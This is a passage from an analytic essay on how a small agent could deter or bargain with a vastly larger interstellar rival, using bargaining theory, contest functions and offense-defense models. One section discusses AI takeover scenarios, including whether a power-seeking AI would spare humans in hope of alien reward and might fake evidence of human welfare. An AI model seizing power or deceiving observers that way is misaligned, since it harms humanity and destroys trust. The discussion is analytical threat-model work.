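Suppose the agent's work lets the rival get a fraction f more out of each of its N star systems. Then

τ = fN.

For a rival with ten trillion systems, an improvement of one part in a trillion makes τ equal to 10. One star's threat of retaliation is weak against such a rival, but useful knowledge is worth more to it than to a small rival because it can apply the knowledge in more places.

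But such a rival also has ten trillion systems in which to do its own research. Seizing the home system and devoting it to research would add about one part in ten trillion to its research capacity. If the agent is exactly as good at research as the rival's machines would be, and hands over everything it discovers, τ is about 1. It falls below 1 once the agent keeps some energy for its planet and its defences. Ordinary services can therefore bring τ close to 1, but to raise it above 1 the agent has to do something the rival can't do for itself.

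A technologically mature civilization, one that has already invented everything useful, would gain nothing from the agent's engineering, although it might still want the agent's history or art. The agent may also have to deal with only the nearest colony. If that colony has ten systems, the agent would have to raise their output by a tenth to bring τ up to 1. An agent that knows nothing about its future rival should therefore plan on a τ close to zero, although it could be higher.

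### Why only a continuing flow protects

According to a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, many social scientists think war usually brings greater losses and risks than trade when the parties are rational, well informed and able to negotiate. Even if this is true, the danger to the agent is an attack so quick that the rival avoids a war. Whether trade prevents that attack depends on what the rival still expects to receive from trade.

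Suppose the agent has an archive worth five home systems to the rival. If it sends everything at once, τ falls from 5 to 0, because the rival can then copy the archive itself and no longer needs the agent. If the agent sends it at a steady rate over a billion years, the unsent part is worth less than one home system after 800 million years. Keeping the last fifth for ever doesn't solve this, because a rival that expected it would know that nothing more was coming after 800 million years. The part sent just before then would be the last that could protect the agent, and the same reasoning applies to that part, and so on back to the beginning.

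A service that the rival needs every year doesn't run out in this way. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people could wipe out but protect because crops need pollination. Wolves similarly leave young baboons alone in places where adult baboons help the wolves find rodents. Bees get this protection without negotiating or making threats, but a cheap machine that pollinated crops would remove the reason for it.

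The rival might copy the worker as well as its work. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take a trading partner apart once it could rearrange the same atoms into a better one. An agent that is a computer program is especially easy to copy. Letting a rival run its program would help prove that it was peaceful, as in the negotiations over a border, but the rival could then put the copy to work and would no longer need the original. The agent may have to choose between being trusted and being irreplaceable, though it could send a small program that proves its intentions and leaves out the abilities it sells.

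### Sparing one's makers in case aliens care

Some writers have argued that the possibility of trade with aliens would protect humans from an AI that had seized power and had no use for them. Aliens might later pay the AI for having kept humans alive, or trust it more because it had treated a weaker party well. Keeping humans alive also leaves the AI free to change its mind. *Message to Any Future AI* proposes a broader bargain between humans, AI and later intelligences, including aliens, that encourages all of them to preserve life even if they can't communicate.

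Even a small chance that aliens would reward an AI for sparing humans could be reason enough to do so, because it would take so few resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that sparing humans would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, using up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If the AI saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting aliens that would reward it, a reward worth a millionth of those resources would justify the delay. The notes give a probability of about 85 per cent that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, though this includes motives unrelated to aliens.

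A reader of the notes is much less hopeful, and gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance that an AI would care about humans because of possible deals with aliens. The aliens would need to be sad that humans in particular no longer existed, and a trillion happy beings somewhere else couldn't make up for that loss. Plenty of kind civilizations might not feel this way.

Payment might also take a long time to arrive. If contact is 500 million years away, as it could be in Hanson and colleagues' model, an AI that discounts the future by only one part in 100 million a year would value the payment at less than 1 per cent of its size. AIs racing one another might be unwilling to lose even a month. An AI could also fear that humans would build a competitor, and a small payment wouldn't outweigh that reason to kill them.

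*But why would the AI kill us?* accepts that an AI might plausibly store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens instead of keeping the people alive, which would let it use the Earth for something else. If the AI could fake evidence that humans were thriving, it might do that instead. Sparing humans is also too small a sacrifice to earn trust, because a ruthless AI could give up a billionth of its resources to look gentle.

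A small agent could hope for similar protection from a large rival that expects to meet other civilizations later. Sparing one system among ten trillion would mean giving up even less than sparing the Earth, and the rival could point to the agent as a neighbour it had left in peace. Strangers could check this more easily than the welfare of humans, because an untouched planet is visible from far away. But the restraint would be weak evidence of good intentions, because the rival would have given up so little. The rival would also have no reason to spare an agent whose destruction nobody else could notice.

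## Whether bargaining power depends on resources already held

A small agent that can't make itself useful to a rival may still strike a deal, but deals usually reflect what each side could get without one. Workers with savings can hold out for better wages than workers who need their next pay packet. An agent that never expanded would have the output of one star, while its rival might have that of a galaxy. The smaller agent would almost certainly lose a war, so it seems to have no grounds for refusing any offer, however bad.

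Goldstein's model of war between humans and AI systems excludes cases where one side is far more powerful. He thinks strategic models of conflict don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows. If this is also true between stars, an agent with a single star has no bargaining position and should have acquired one before contact.

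### Turning strength into a share

The standard theory of bargaining goes back to the mathematician John Nash and *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of what the two sides gain over their disagreement points. If the deal gives them u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub>, and their disagreement points are d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub>, it maximizes

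(u<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>A</sub>)(u<sub>B</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>).

When two sides divide something that both value in the same way, the Nash bargaining solution gives each what it would get without an agreement, plus half of what they save by agreeing. Suppose they dispute 100 star systems, and war would on average leave one side with 60 and the other with 10, and destroy 30. The Nash solution gives the first side 75 and the second 25.

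*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) derives the same even split of the savings more simply. Each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness wins a larger share but raises the risk that the talks collapse. A side that already expects the larger share would lose more if they collapsed, so it has less reason to be tough.

To estimate the disagreement point, economists use a contest function, which turns forces into a chance of winning:

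p = a<sup>m</sup> / (a<sup>m</sup> + b<sup>m</sup>).

Here a and b are the forces on each side, and m measures how much an advantage in force matters. A side with twice the other's force has odds of two to one if m is 1, and four to one if m is 2. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that as m grows without limit, the formula approaches an older military model in which the larger force always wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of such functions, so the values of m below are only examples.

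Suppose the agent commits everything from its one star, the rival commits everything from 100 billion stars (10<sup>11</sup>), and they fight over the total.

| m | Agent's chance of winning | The same fraction of the total, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 in a million | 316,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> | One hundred-billionth |

If m is 1, a deal that followed these odds would leave the agent with about what it already has, which is all it wants, but if m is 2, the agent would get almost nothing. Moderate expansion wouldn't help in that case, because an agent with 1,000 stars would get only a hundred-thousandth of one star. It would need about 316,000 stars before its share came to a single star, so on this view bargaining power requires expansion on an enormous scale.

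### What a war for one star is worth

But a rival with 100 billion stars keeps them whether or not it attacks the home system, and would gain only one more by taking it.

Let the home be worth 1 to the agent and 1 to the rival, each in its own units, and suppose the rival is certain to win a war. Let c be everything the war would cost the rival, including the ships and energy it uses, the damage from retaliation and the loss of a trading partner. War then leaves the agent with 0 and the rival with 1 − c. If a deal lets the agent keep a share x of its home, the agent gains x compared with war, and the rival gains (1 − x) − (1 − c), or c − x. The Nash solution maximizes x(c − x), which gives

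x = c/2.

If war would cost the rival half of what the home is worth, the agent keeps a quarter of its home. If war would cost the rival at least twice what the home is worth, the agent keeps all of it. The rival's total wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if it changes c, the rival's cost of war.

Keeping a quarter of the home could mean either keeping a quarter of the star's output or drawing lots for a one-in-four chance of keeping everything. An agent that needs only a tenth of the system's resources is secure once c reaches 0.2.

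The threshold of 2 assumes that the rival will carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it. If c is 1.5, attacking would leave the rival half a home worse off than going away, so the agent has no reason to believe the threat unless the rival has bound itself to attack. Nash (1953) extended his bargaining theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, where each side chooses a threat in advance and must carry it out if the talks fail. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other indefinitely. Neighbours that plan for billions of years might therefore be able to make such threats credible without binding themselves in advance.

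If the rival can't make its threat credible, nothing happens when talks fail, and the agent keeps its home. The rival will fight only if it expects to gain 1 − c, so the agent has to offer it exactly that much. The agent keeps a share c of its home, and all of it once c reaches 1.

| Cost of war to the rival (c) | Agent keeps, if the rival can bind itself to attack | Agent keeps, if the rival attacks only when it gains |
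|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |

### Where this calculation can go wrong

The calculation assumes that war is worth nothing to the agent. If the agent had a chance w of keeping its home in a war, its share would rise to w + c/2. Its share would fall if a rival could commit to carrying out a threat that the agent considers worse than losing its home. If the agent valued that outcome at −1, its share would be (c − 1)/2, and c would have to reach 3 before the agent kept everything.

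The agent's attitude to partial losses also matters. If it values a share x of its home at the square root of x, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole, the Nash solution leaves it c/3 and the threshold again rises to 3. Rasmusen's model similarly gives a smaller share to the more risk-averse side. An agent that cares about one place would have these preferences if most of what it valued depended on keeping some small part of the home.

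The calculation also assumes that the rival wants only resources. If it also fears the agent, the fear premium σ adds to its gain from war, and the thresholds rise from 2 and 1 to 2 + σ and 1 + σ. In the earlier examples, σ ranged from 0.005, which hardly changes the result, to a million, at which no plausible defence of one star would be enough.

In Goldstein's ant-hill example, ants have no bargaining power over a person because they can't do much harm to someone who steps on them, which corresponds to a c close to zero. But c measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize, so it doesn't necessarily fall when the rival grows. Most people leave a wasps' nest alone because wasps sting, even though the nest is also tiny compared with a person.

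### Why the poorer side may arm more heavily

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that weaker contenders often improve their position against stronger ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show how this works when nobody enforces property rights. In their model, each side divides its resources between guns and goods, and the winner takes all the goods both sides produced.

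Suppose m is 1, and one side starts with 140 units and the other with 60. Each side does best by putting 50 into guns. The richer side then makes 90 units of goods and the poorer side 10, and each has an even chance of taking the combined 100. Both can expect 50, although one started with more than twice as much as the other. Compared with neither side arming, the richer side loses 90 and the poorer side 10.

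This complete levelling requires the poorer side to start with more than a third of what the richer side has. With one star against 100 billion, the poorer side would put everything it has into guns. If m is 1, the richer side's best reply is to spend about 316,000 stars' worth on guns, a tiny part of its wealth. The poorer side then has about a 1 in 316,000 chance of winning everything, worth about 316,000 stars on average. If m is 2, its chance is worth about 2,900 stars. It can expect less than its original star only when m is above roughly 11. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side gains relatively only when superior force is decisive enough.

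If the two sides fought, an agent with a local goal would have only a 1 in 316,000 chance of keeping its home, the same as its chance of owning a galaxy. If they instead divided the goods according to those odds, the agent would get 316,000 stars' worth and need only one star's worth. The model overstates how much the agent could gain, though, because it treats everything the rival produces as open to capture.

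Being more productive can also make a side less powerful. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas' model, a side that is four times as productive as its opponent has only a one-third chance of winning when m is 1, because it gives up more goods for each gun it builds. An agent with a local goal is an extreme case of the less productive side, since it has little use for its spare output besides building guns.

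Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments in which 279 people chose between producing income and fighting over it. Some participants kept the same partner, while others met a new one each round. Their choices were much closer to the self-interested prediction than to the cooperative one, and the results supported the paradox of power. Cooperation increased somewhat, mainly between fixed partners and in later rounds. First contact is more like the early rounds, but no experiment can reproduce a gap of 100 billion to one, or the danger of losing everything one cares about.

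### How the bargaining rule changes spending on arms

Arms can be useful even if nobody fires them. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) examines how spending on arms changes both what each side would get if bargaining failed and the amount left to divide. Garfinkel and Skaperdas compare three outcomes for two identical sides. In the example below, each side starts with 100 units, m is 1, and war would destroy a fifth of the goods.

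| What both sides expect | Each spends on guns | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 40 on average |
| A deal that follows the odds of winning | 50 | 50 |
| A deal that splits the savings from peace equally | 44 | 56 |

The third rule discourages arming because part of each side's share doesn't depend on its forces. If war would leave a fraction φ of the goods intact, a side with a chance p of winning gets

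φp + (1 − φ)/2.

In a bargain, even a side that is certain to lose a war gets half the value that the war would destroy, for the same reason that the agent keeps c/2 of its home.

Long-term planning can undo this because winning a war saves a side the cost of staying armed, as in Powell's model. In a two-period version, if m is 1 and both periods matter equally, two equal sides will fight when war would destroy less than a fifth of the resources, even though a deal would leave both better off in the first period.

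Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, compared three rules for dividing disputed land to see which leads to the least spending on arms. The split-the-surplus rule gives both sides the same gain over war. The other two rules also depend on each side's best possible deal, which is the most the other side would concede rather than fight. The equal-sacrifice rule makes both sides give up the same amount from their best possible deals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the distance between its war payoff and its best possible deal.

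Suppose two sides are dividing one block of land, have no other land, and value the land they get at the square root of its size. If an arms build-up raises one side's chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 per cent, its share of the land rises from 50 to 64 per cent under split-the-surplus, to 61 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and to 58 under equal sacrifice. The less extra land a side can gain by building weapons, the fewer it builds. Anbarci and colleagues prove that, for identical sides, spending on arms is highest under split-the-surplus and lowest under equal sacrifice, so both sides do best under equal sacrifice. Their proof doesn't cover the Nash solution, but in their simulations it behaved more like Kalai–Smorodinsky than like the other two.

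When the sides are very unequal, there may be no rule that is best for both. In the example, raising a side's chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent adds about 10 percentage points to its share under equal sacrifice but only 8 under split-the-surplus, so the ranking reverses. Anbarci and colleagues found numerically that their ranking failed only when the sides differed substantially, as one star and a galaxy surely do.

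Trade can reduce arming further. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* finds that if the gains from trade are large, either equal sacrifice or split-the-surplus can support peace without arms, while Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. If the gains are small, every rule in the paper leads to some arming. Since a small agent should expect little from trade, it will probably have to arm under any of these rules.

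### Rules that ignore threats

A rule could also take threats out of the calculation altogether, most simply by a coin toss for the home system. Suppose two sides would otherwise fight for it, m is 1, and one of them can build forces more cheaply. In equilibrium, each side's expected gain from fighting, after paying for its forces, is the square of its chance of winning. The coin toss is worth 0.5, so the stronger side refuses it if its chance of winning is above about 71 per cent, which happens when each unit of force costs it less than about two fifths of what the other side pays per unit. The weaker side always prefers the toss.

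In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor tries to make a more general rule less sensitive to threats. The starting point is the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) solution, in which each side chooses a fallback strategy in case the talks fail. The two strategies determine the disagreement point, and the sides divide the gains from there. Under this rule, a side can gain by choosing a fallback that hurts the other side, even if it also does some harm to itself. Diffractor proposes "kinder fallback points" as a promising option but treats the question as open.

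If a kinder fallback means doing whatever is best for oneself, without trying to hurt the other side, it would help the agent only when war costs the rival more than the home is worth. At a c of 1.5, the rival's kinder fallback is to leave, so the agent keeps everything. At a c of 0.5, the rival still does best by taking the star. It would attack even if there were nobody to bargain with, so it isn't making a threat to get a better deal. This rule lowers the threshold from 2 to 1 but doesn't protect the agent below 1.

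To protect the agent further, the two sides would have to disregard the possibility of conquest, perhaps by agreeing that each keeps whatever it held at first contact. This rule would give an agent with a local goal all it wants. But it would also reward whoever had claimed the most before contact, so civilizations would have more reason to expand early the more widely they expected others to follow it.

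A stronger party has good reason to refuse these rules. In the square-root example, a side with an 80 per cent chance of winning a war gets 88 per cent of the land under split-the-surplus but only 76 per cent under equal sacrifice. Two equal sides recover these losses by spending less on arms, but a civilization with a galaxy already spends almost nothing on arms against an opponent with one star. The rival may also reasonably ask who would hold a stronger civilization to the same rule.

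A rival might accept a rule that requires it to give up resources if it expects to meet a stronger civilization later. Suppose the rule requires giving up one star, and the stronger civilization would spare all 100 billion of the rival's stars only if the rival had respected the rule. Giving up the star would then be worthwhile if the chance of such a meeting were above 1 in 100 billion. This depends on the stronger civilization following the same rule and learning how the rival behaved, and two strangers have no particular reason to choose the same rule.

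### Which resources count

To see which resources matter, suppose the agent has forces a at home, and a rival that wants only the star decides how large an attacking force b to send. Both are in units of what the home is worth to the rival, and m is 1. The rival chooses b to maximize b/(a + b) − b, which gives

b = √a − a.

The last column of the table shows the Nash solution if the rival would launch this attack when talks failed.

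| Agent's forces at home | Rival's best attack | Rival's chance of winning | Rival's expected gain from war | Share of its home the agent keeps in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.81 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 62% |
| 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 | 88% |
| 1 | None | – | 0 | 100% |

The rival could send a billion times as much and be almost sure of winning, but it would use up far more than it gained, so its total wealth does not affect the amounts in the table. If m is 2, the agent needs forces worth only about half as much as the home to make every attack a net loss for the rival. An advantage for defenders also lowers the requirement. If each unit of the agent's forces counts as k units, the agent needs only 1/k of the amount in the table.

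The table assumes that the rival uses up every unit of force it sends. A large civilization probably has a standing fleet built for other purposes and would get most of it back after an attack. If an attack uses up only a hundredth of the fleet's value, the agent needs 100 times the forces in the table to deter it. This is the main way a rival's size gives it bargaining power over a small neighbour.

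Hirshleifer also proposed a contest function that depends on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio. He thinks it fits wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors, because a side that sends no forces can still keep something. In his example, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units of force, and the second commits none but still keeps nearly 7 per cent of the prize. In a dispute over the home system, the agent is likely to be the side that cares more, so a rival might be the one to give up. But the weaker side keeps much less when the gap in forces is large. Against a force of 200 units, an undefended side would keep only 0.03 per cent.

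Distance favours the agent at first. In *Nonparasitic Warlords and Geographic Distance*, Hionis models two warlords at opposite ends of a line and finds that the one closer to the fighting needs to put less into warriors. At contact, the rival can use only the resources it has nearby. Ships from the far side of a galaxy like the Milky Way would need about 100,000 years to arrive, but a patient rival can wait for them.

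More territory would help the agent if it could bring the forces home before contact. Suppose each star can supply forces equal to a tenth of the home's worth. An agent with ten stars, far fewer than the 316,000 in the first calculation, could then gather all its forces around its home and reach the level at which the rival in the table doesn't attack. It could give up the other nine stars. Spreading the forces evenly over all ten wouldn't reach that level, because each star would still have defences equal to only a tenth of its own worth.

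Military forces have to be able to hurt the rival to give an agent bargaining power. Ships around the home can't stop a laser from destroying a planet on a known orbit, so against that attack the agent's bargaining power comes from what it could still destroy afterwards with weapons hidden far from the target. If the rival is frightened, even forces that can hurt it have to reach about 1 + σ times the home's worth. If σ is a million and each star supplies a tenth of the home's worth, the agent would need about ten million stars, and claiming them would give the rival more to fear.

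## A worked comparison with numbers

The five quantities from the start of the comparison combine into one inequality that shows how much defence an agent needs. The inequality is an illustration built for this comparison, not an established model, and most of the numbers used with it are invented.

### What the rival weighs up

If the rival attacks and wins, it gets the home system, which is worth 1 by definition. It also removes an agent that might be dangerous later, which is worth the fear premium, σ. Its total gain is 1 + σ.

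To win, the rival has to overcome the agent's defences. If the agent has spent D on them, and each unit takes k units to overcome, the rival uses up kD. It also expects to lose ρ through retaliation, and it gives up trade worth τ. A rival that compares its losses with its gains will leave the home system alone if

kD + ρ + τ ≥ 1 + σ.

The left-hand side is the cost of war, written as c in the bargaining calculations. If the rival can commit to attacking even at a loss, the 1 becomes a 2, as in the Nash solution. If the rival fears the agent but has no use for the system, the 1 disappears.

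The cost ratio, k, follows a definition from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

A gain of 1 may be too high for a greedy rival, because war damages the prize. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invader that inherits the damage to any territory it wins. In that model, the defender is more than twice as likely to win as the invader, even if fighting is equally hard for both. If a war would ruin half of the home system, a greedy rival would gain only 0.5, but the damage wouldn't matter to a frightened rival.

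### Defence alone in four cases

Without retaliation or trade, the agent needs

D = (1 + σ) / k.

The table applies this to a high and a low cost ratio, with and without a large fear premium. It converts D into territory by assuming that each star system can supply a tenth as much force as the home system, and that stars are as common as they are near the Sun.

| k | σ | D needed | Star systems needed, including home | Distance to the farthest |
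|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | – |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 19 light-years |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100.1 | 1,001 | 40 light-years |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,010 | 100,100 | 190 light-years |

The agent can stay at home and rely on defence only in the first case. On these assumptions, one system is enough when k is at least 10(1 + σ), so a fear premium (σ) of 1 raises the required k from 10 to 20. But even the last case requires only about a millionth of the stars in a galaxy of 100 billion.

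A k of 0.1 is generous if the rival only wants to destroy a planet on a known orbit. A laser would need a week of one star's output to do that, which is two parts in 100 billion of what the star produces in a billion years. If the rival values the system for that output, no shield could raise the energy needed by enough to deter an attack. The agent would have to rely on retaliation and trade, and the 100,100 systems would be useful mainly as places to keep weapons.

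*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds a related pattern in a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defenders have a strong advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence requires heavy arming and any war is large. If attackers have a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker, which helps little if an agent can lose everything it cares about in such a war.

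### What retaliation and trade can replace

Each unit of ρ or τ reduces the D needed by 1/k. Retaliation and trade are therefore most useful where defence works badly.

In the second case in the table, k is 0.1 and the agent needs 100 systems. Suppose it hides weapons that could destroy five home systems' worth of the rival's property, and the rival puts the chance of punishment at 0.185, the figure from Korhonen's example. This makes ρ about 0.93. The required D falls from 10 to 0.75, so the agent needs eight systems instead of 100, plus the resources to build the hidden weapons.

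Trade can remove the need for a colony. If k is 5 and σ is zero, the agent needs a D of 0.2, which takes two systems. If the rival would also lose research worth half a home system by attacking, the D needed falls to 0.1, and the agent needs only its home system.

Neither the hidden weapons nor the research helps much against a very frightened rival. In the last case, the two together would reduce the D needed from 10,010 to about 9,996.

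Weapons for retaliation also use resources that could have gone into defence. If each unit spent on them raises ρ by h, the agent should prefer them whenever h is greater than k. This favours retaliation for a planet exposed to lasers, where k is close to zero. But if Branwen is right that mutual deterrence fails in space, h is close to zero too, and the planet has little protection except trade or going unnoticed.

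### When strength itself causes alarm

So far the fear premium has stayed the same however strong the agent becomes. It is more likely to grow. Suppose

σ = σ<sub>0</sub> + βD,

where σ<sub>0</sub> is the fear that a defenceless agent would cause and β is the extra fear caused by each unit of defence spending. Without retaliation or trade, the rival holds back if kD ≥ 1 + σ<sub>0</sub> + βD. When k is greater than β, this means that

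D ≥ (1 + σ<sub>0</sub>) / (k − β).

If β is at least k, no amount of defence is enough to deter an attack, because each extra unit adds at least as much to the appeal of attacking as to the attacker's losses. With k at 10 and σ<sub>0</sub> at zero, the D needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply as β increases.

| β | D needed | Star systems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 |
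| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 or more | No amount is enough | – |

When β is greater than k, the agent does best to spend nothing on defence. It is then safe only if ρ + τ is at least 1 + σ<sub>0</sub>.

Weapons alone may not raise β much. Millidge notes that the lasers a defender would use to deflect projectiles could also attack other civilizations. Suppose each unit of D spent on lasers could destroy two home systems' worth of the rival's property, and the rival sees a 1 per cent chance that the agent will attack unprovoked. Each unit then adds only 0.02 to β. If the rival also sees a 0.185 chance that the lasers would survive an attack and be used to retaliate, each unit adds 0.37 to ρ, far more than it adds to β.

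Territory can cause much more alarm, because it suggests that the agent may keep growing. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-trillion chance that the agent would one day take a tenth of the rival's ten trillion stars made σ equal to 1. If each star the agent claims raises that chance by another one in a trillion, it adds 1 to σ but only 0.1 units to D, so β is 10. Even with a k of 10, the extra fear cancels the extra defence.

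The agent could try to look harmless by building only things that can't attack. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes how international relations scholars disagree about whether this kind of signal works. Defensive realists, who think states mainly want security, hold that a state's choice of forces may reveal its intentions. Offensive realists, who think states seek as much power as they can get, consider this hopeless because aggressors have an incentive to look harmless too. An aggressor could, for example, build only shields until it was ready to attack.

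A low k may also raise β. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the easier it is to attack, the more states should feel threatened by one another and the more inclined they should be to attack first. The neighbours of a poorly defended agent may therefore be especially nervous about any attempt it makes to improve its defences.

### Adding the price of expansion

An agent that needs more than one system has to expand to get the rest. Launch energy is the smallest part of what this requires, if the energy estimates are roughly right. Sending two of Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy fusion probes to each target would take about a year and a half of the star's output, even for the 100,099 colonies in the last case.

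This estimate is more uncertain than it appears. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe’s Mass*, a forum post, points out that the fuel a probe needs for braking depends very strongly on the rocket's specific impulse, which measures how much push it gets from each kilogram of fuel. Oliver Habryka, whom the post credits with noticing the problem, doubted that Armstrong and Sandberg's specific impulse values were achievable.

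The doubt matters much less for an agent that wants only nearby stars. If the fusion rocket's specific impulse were half as high, launching at 80 per cent of light speed would take roughly 700,000 years of the star's output instead of a year and a half. But the agent could send the same payloads at 10 per cent of light speed, which would take about eight seconds of output even with the worse rocket. At that speed the farthest probes would arrive after about 1,900 years, a short wait for an agent that plans over billions of years.

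Goal drift is a more serious problem. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of arriving over the next billion years and destroying the home system unless the agent can deter it. Suppose also that enough territory would deter the rival completely, but each colony has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of destroying the home system.

| Case | Colonies | Chance that a colony destroys the home system | Chance per colony at which expansion stops being worthwhile |
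|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1, σ = 0 | 99 | 0.1% | 1 in 940 |
| k = 10, σ = 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 9,500 |
| k = 0.1, σ = 1,000 | 100,099 | 63% | 1 in 950,000 |

Expansion is clearly worthwhile in the first two cases, if it doesn't cause alarm. In the third, the colonies are much more dangerous than the rival. The agent would do better to accept the 10 per cent risk, or to look for ways to make the rival less afraid.

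Reassurance can be worth more than territory even when the colonies are fairly loyal. With k at 10, an agent that persuaded the rival to lower σ from 1,000 to 100 would need 101 systems instead of 1,001.

Each newly claimed star raises the left-hand side of the inequality by 0.1k, so claiming it helps only if it adds less than that to the alarm σ. That limit is 1 at a k of 10 and 0.01 at a k of 0.1, so it is strictest for the agents that most need territory.

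Waiting until a rival appears would postpone both drift and alarm, but the agent might then have too little time to build its forces. If the rival values a billion years of the star's output, forces worth a tenth of that would take the entire output of one star for 100 million years. The agent would have more than 300 million years of warning if the rival set out from a billion light-years away at three quarters of light speed, but far too little if it set out from inside the same galaxy.

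### Where the calculation can mislead

The agent is unlikely to know k, and using its average value can be dangerous. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10, and σ is zero. The average is 3.7, which suggests a D of 0.27. But that deters the rival only if k is 10, which happens one time in three. A D of 1 would take 10 systems and deter the rival two times in three, while a D of 10 would take 100 systems and always deter it.

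The cost ratio may also change as the agent spends more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of a border wall. A wall that covers the whole border is much more than twice as effective as one that covers half, because attackers can go through any gap. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, increased spending by both sides favours the attacker at low levels of spending and the defender at high levels.

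Suppose a shell of sentries around the home system has gaps until D reaches 0.5, so that k is 0.1 before that point and 10 afterwards. An agent that measured k with a few sentries would conclude that it needed 100 systems, when five would be enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence follows this pattern, though defence against swarms of drones might. Relativistic projectiles resemble missiles in some ways and swarms in others, so it isn't clear whether defence against them would follow it.

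More spending can also work against the defender. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models AI in cybersecurity with an attacker that can degrade the defender's systems and gains more from doing so the more the defender has deployed. If something similar happened in space and k fell as 10/(1 + 5D), kD would never reach 2. The agent could still deter a greedy rival with a D of 0.2, but no D would deter a rival whose σ was 1 or more.

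The agent could look for these effects by building a dummy target at another star and attacking it with more and more projectiles. If doubling the defences more than doubled the attack needed to break through, k would be rising. The agent would learn nothing from this test about weapons it hadn't thought of, but it might learn about them by observing a distant war between other civilizations.

The inequality also assumes a single rival. Greedy rivals who joined forces would have to share one star system, so the total prize would not increase. Frightened rivals would each get the full benefit, because removing the agent makes all of them safer. Suppose ten neighbours each have a σ of 100, don't want the system itself, and face a k of 10. A D of 10 deters any one of them from attacking alone, but if they split the cost of an attack, the agent needs a D of 100. Each neighbour might wait for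 another to attack, but the agent can't count on that.

Having more rivals also rules out some defences. Millidge suggests that a civilization facing one known enemy could shelter vital machinery behind a black hole, but a second enemy could fire from the other side. The agent might suspect more rivals if its neighbour kept defences far larger than one small system could justify.

A rival might not weigh costs at all, like the hate-driven attacker that Millidge treats as an exception. Korhonen finds aliens who see eliminating "inferior" species as a sacred duty almost as plausible as aliens who weigh risks as humans do. Against a rival that ignores costs, the agent has to make kD larger than everything the rival can send.

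If the rival has 1,000 systems and each can supply forces worth a tenth of the home system, it can send 100 units. At a k of 10, the agent needs a D of 10, or 100 systems. Against a rival with ten trillion systems, it would need a trillion. The clearest sign that a rival is willing to fight even at a loss would be a past war that it continued long after losing more than it could gain. Refusing a generous offer would be weaker evidence, since the rival might be bluffing.

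A correct calculation may become wrong, because both sides' goals can change over the long delays between stars. Suppose σ starts at 1 and doubles every 100,000 years. With k = 10, the agent needs two systems today and 1,025 in a million years. The change would be too slow to notice in one exchange of messages with a neighbour 200 light-years away. An agent that kept every message might notice that its neighbour was asking about its weapons more often, or that the neighbour's colonies had begun to give different answers to the same question.
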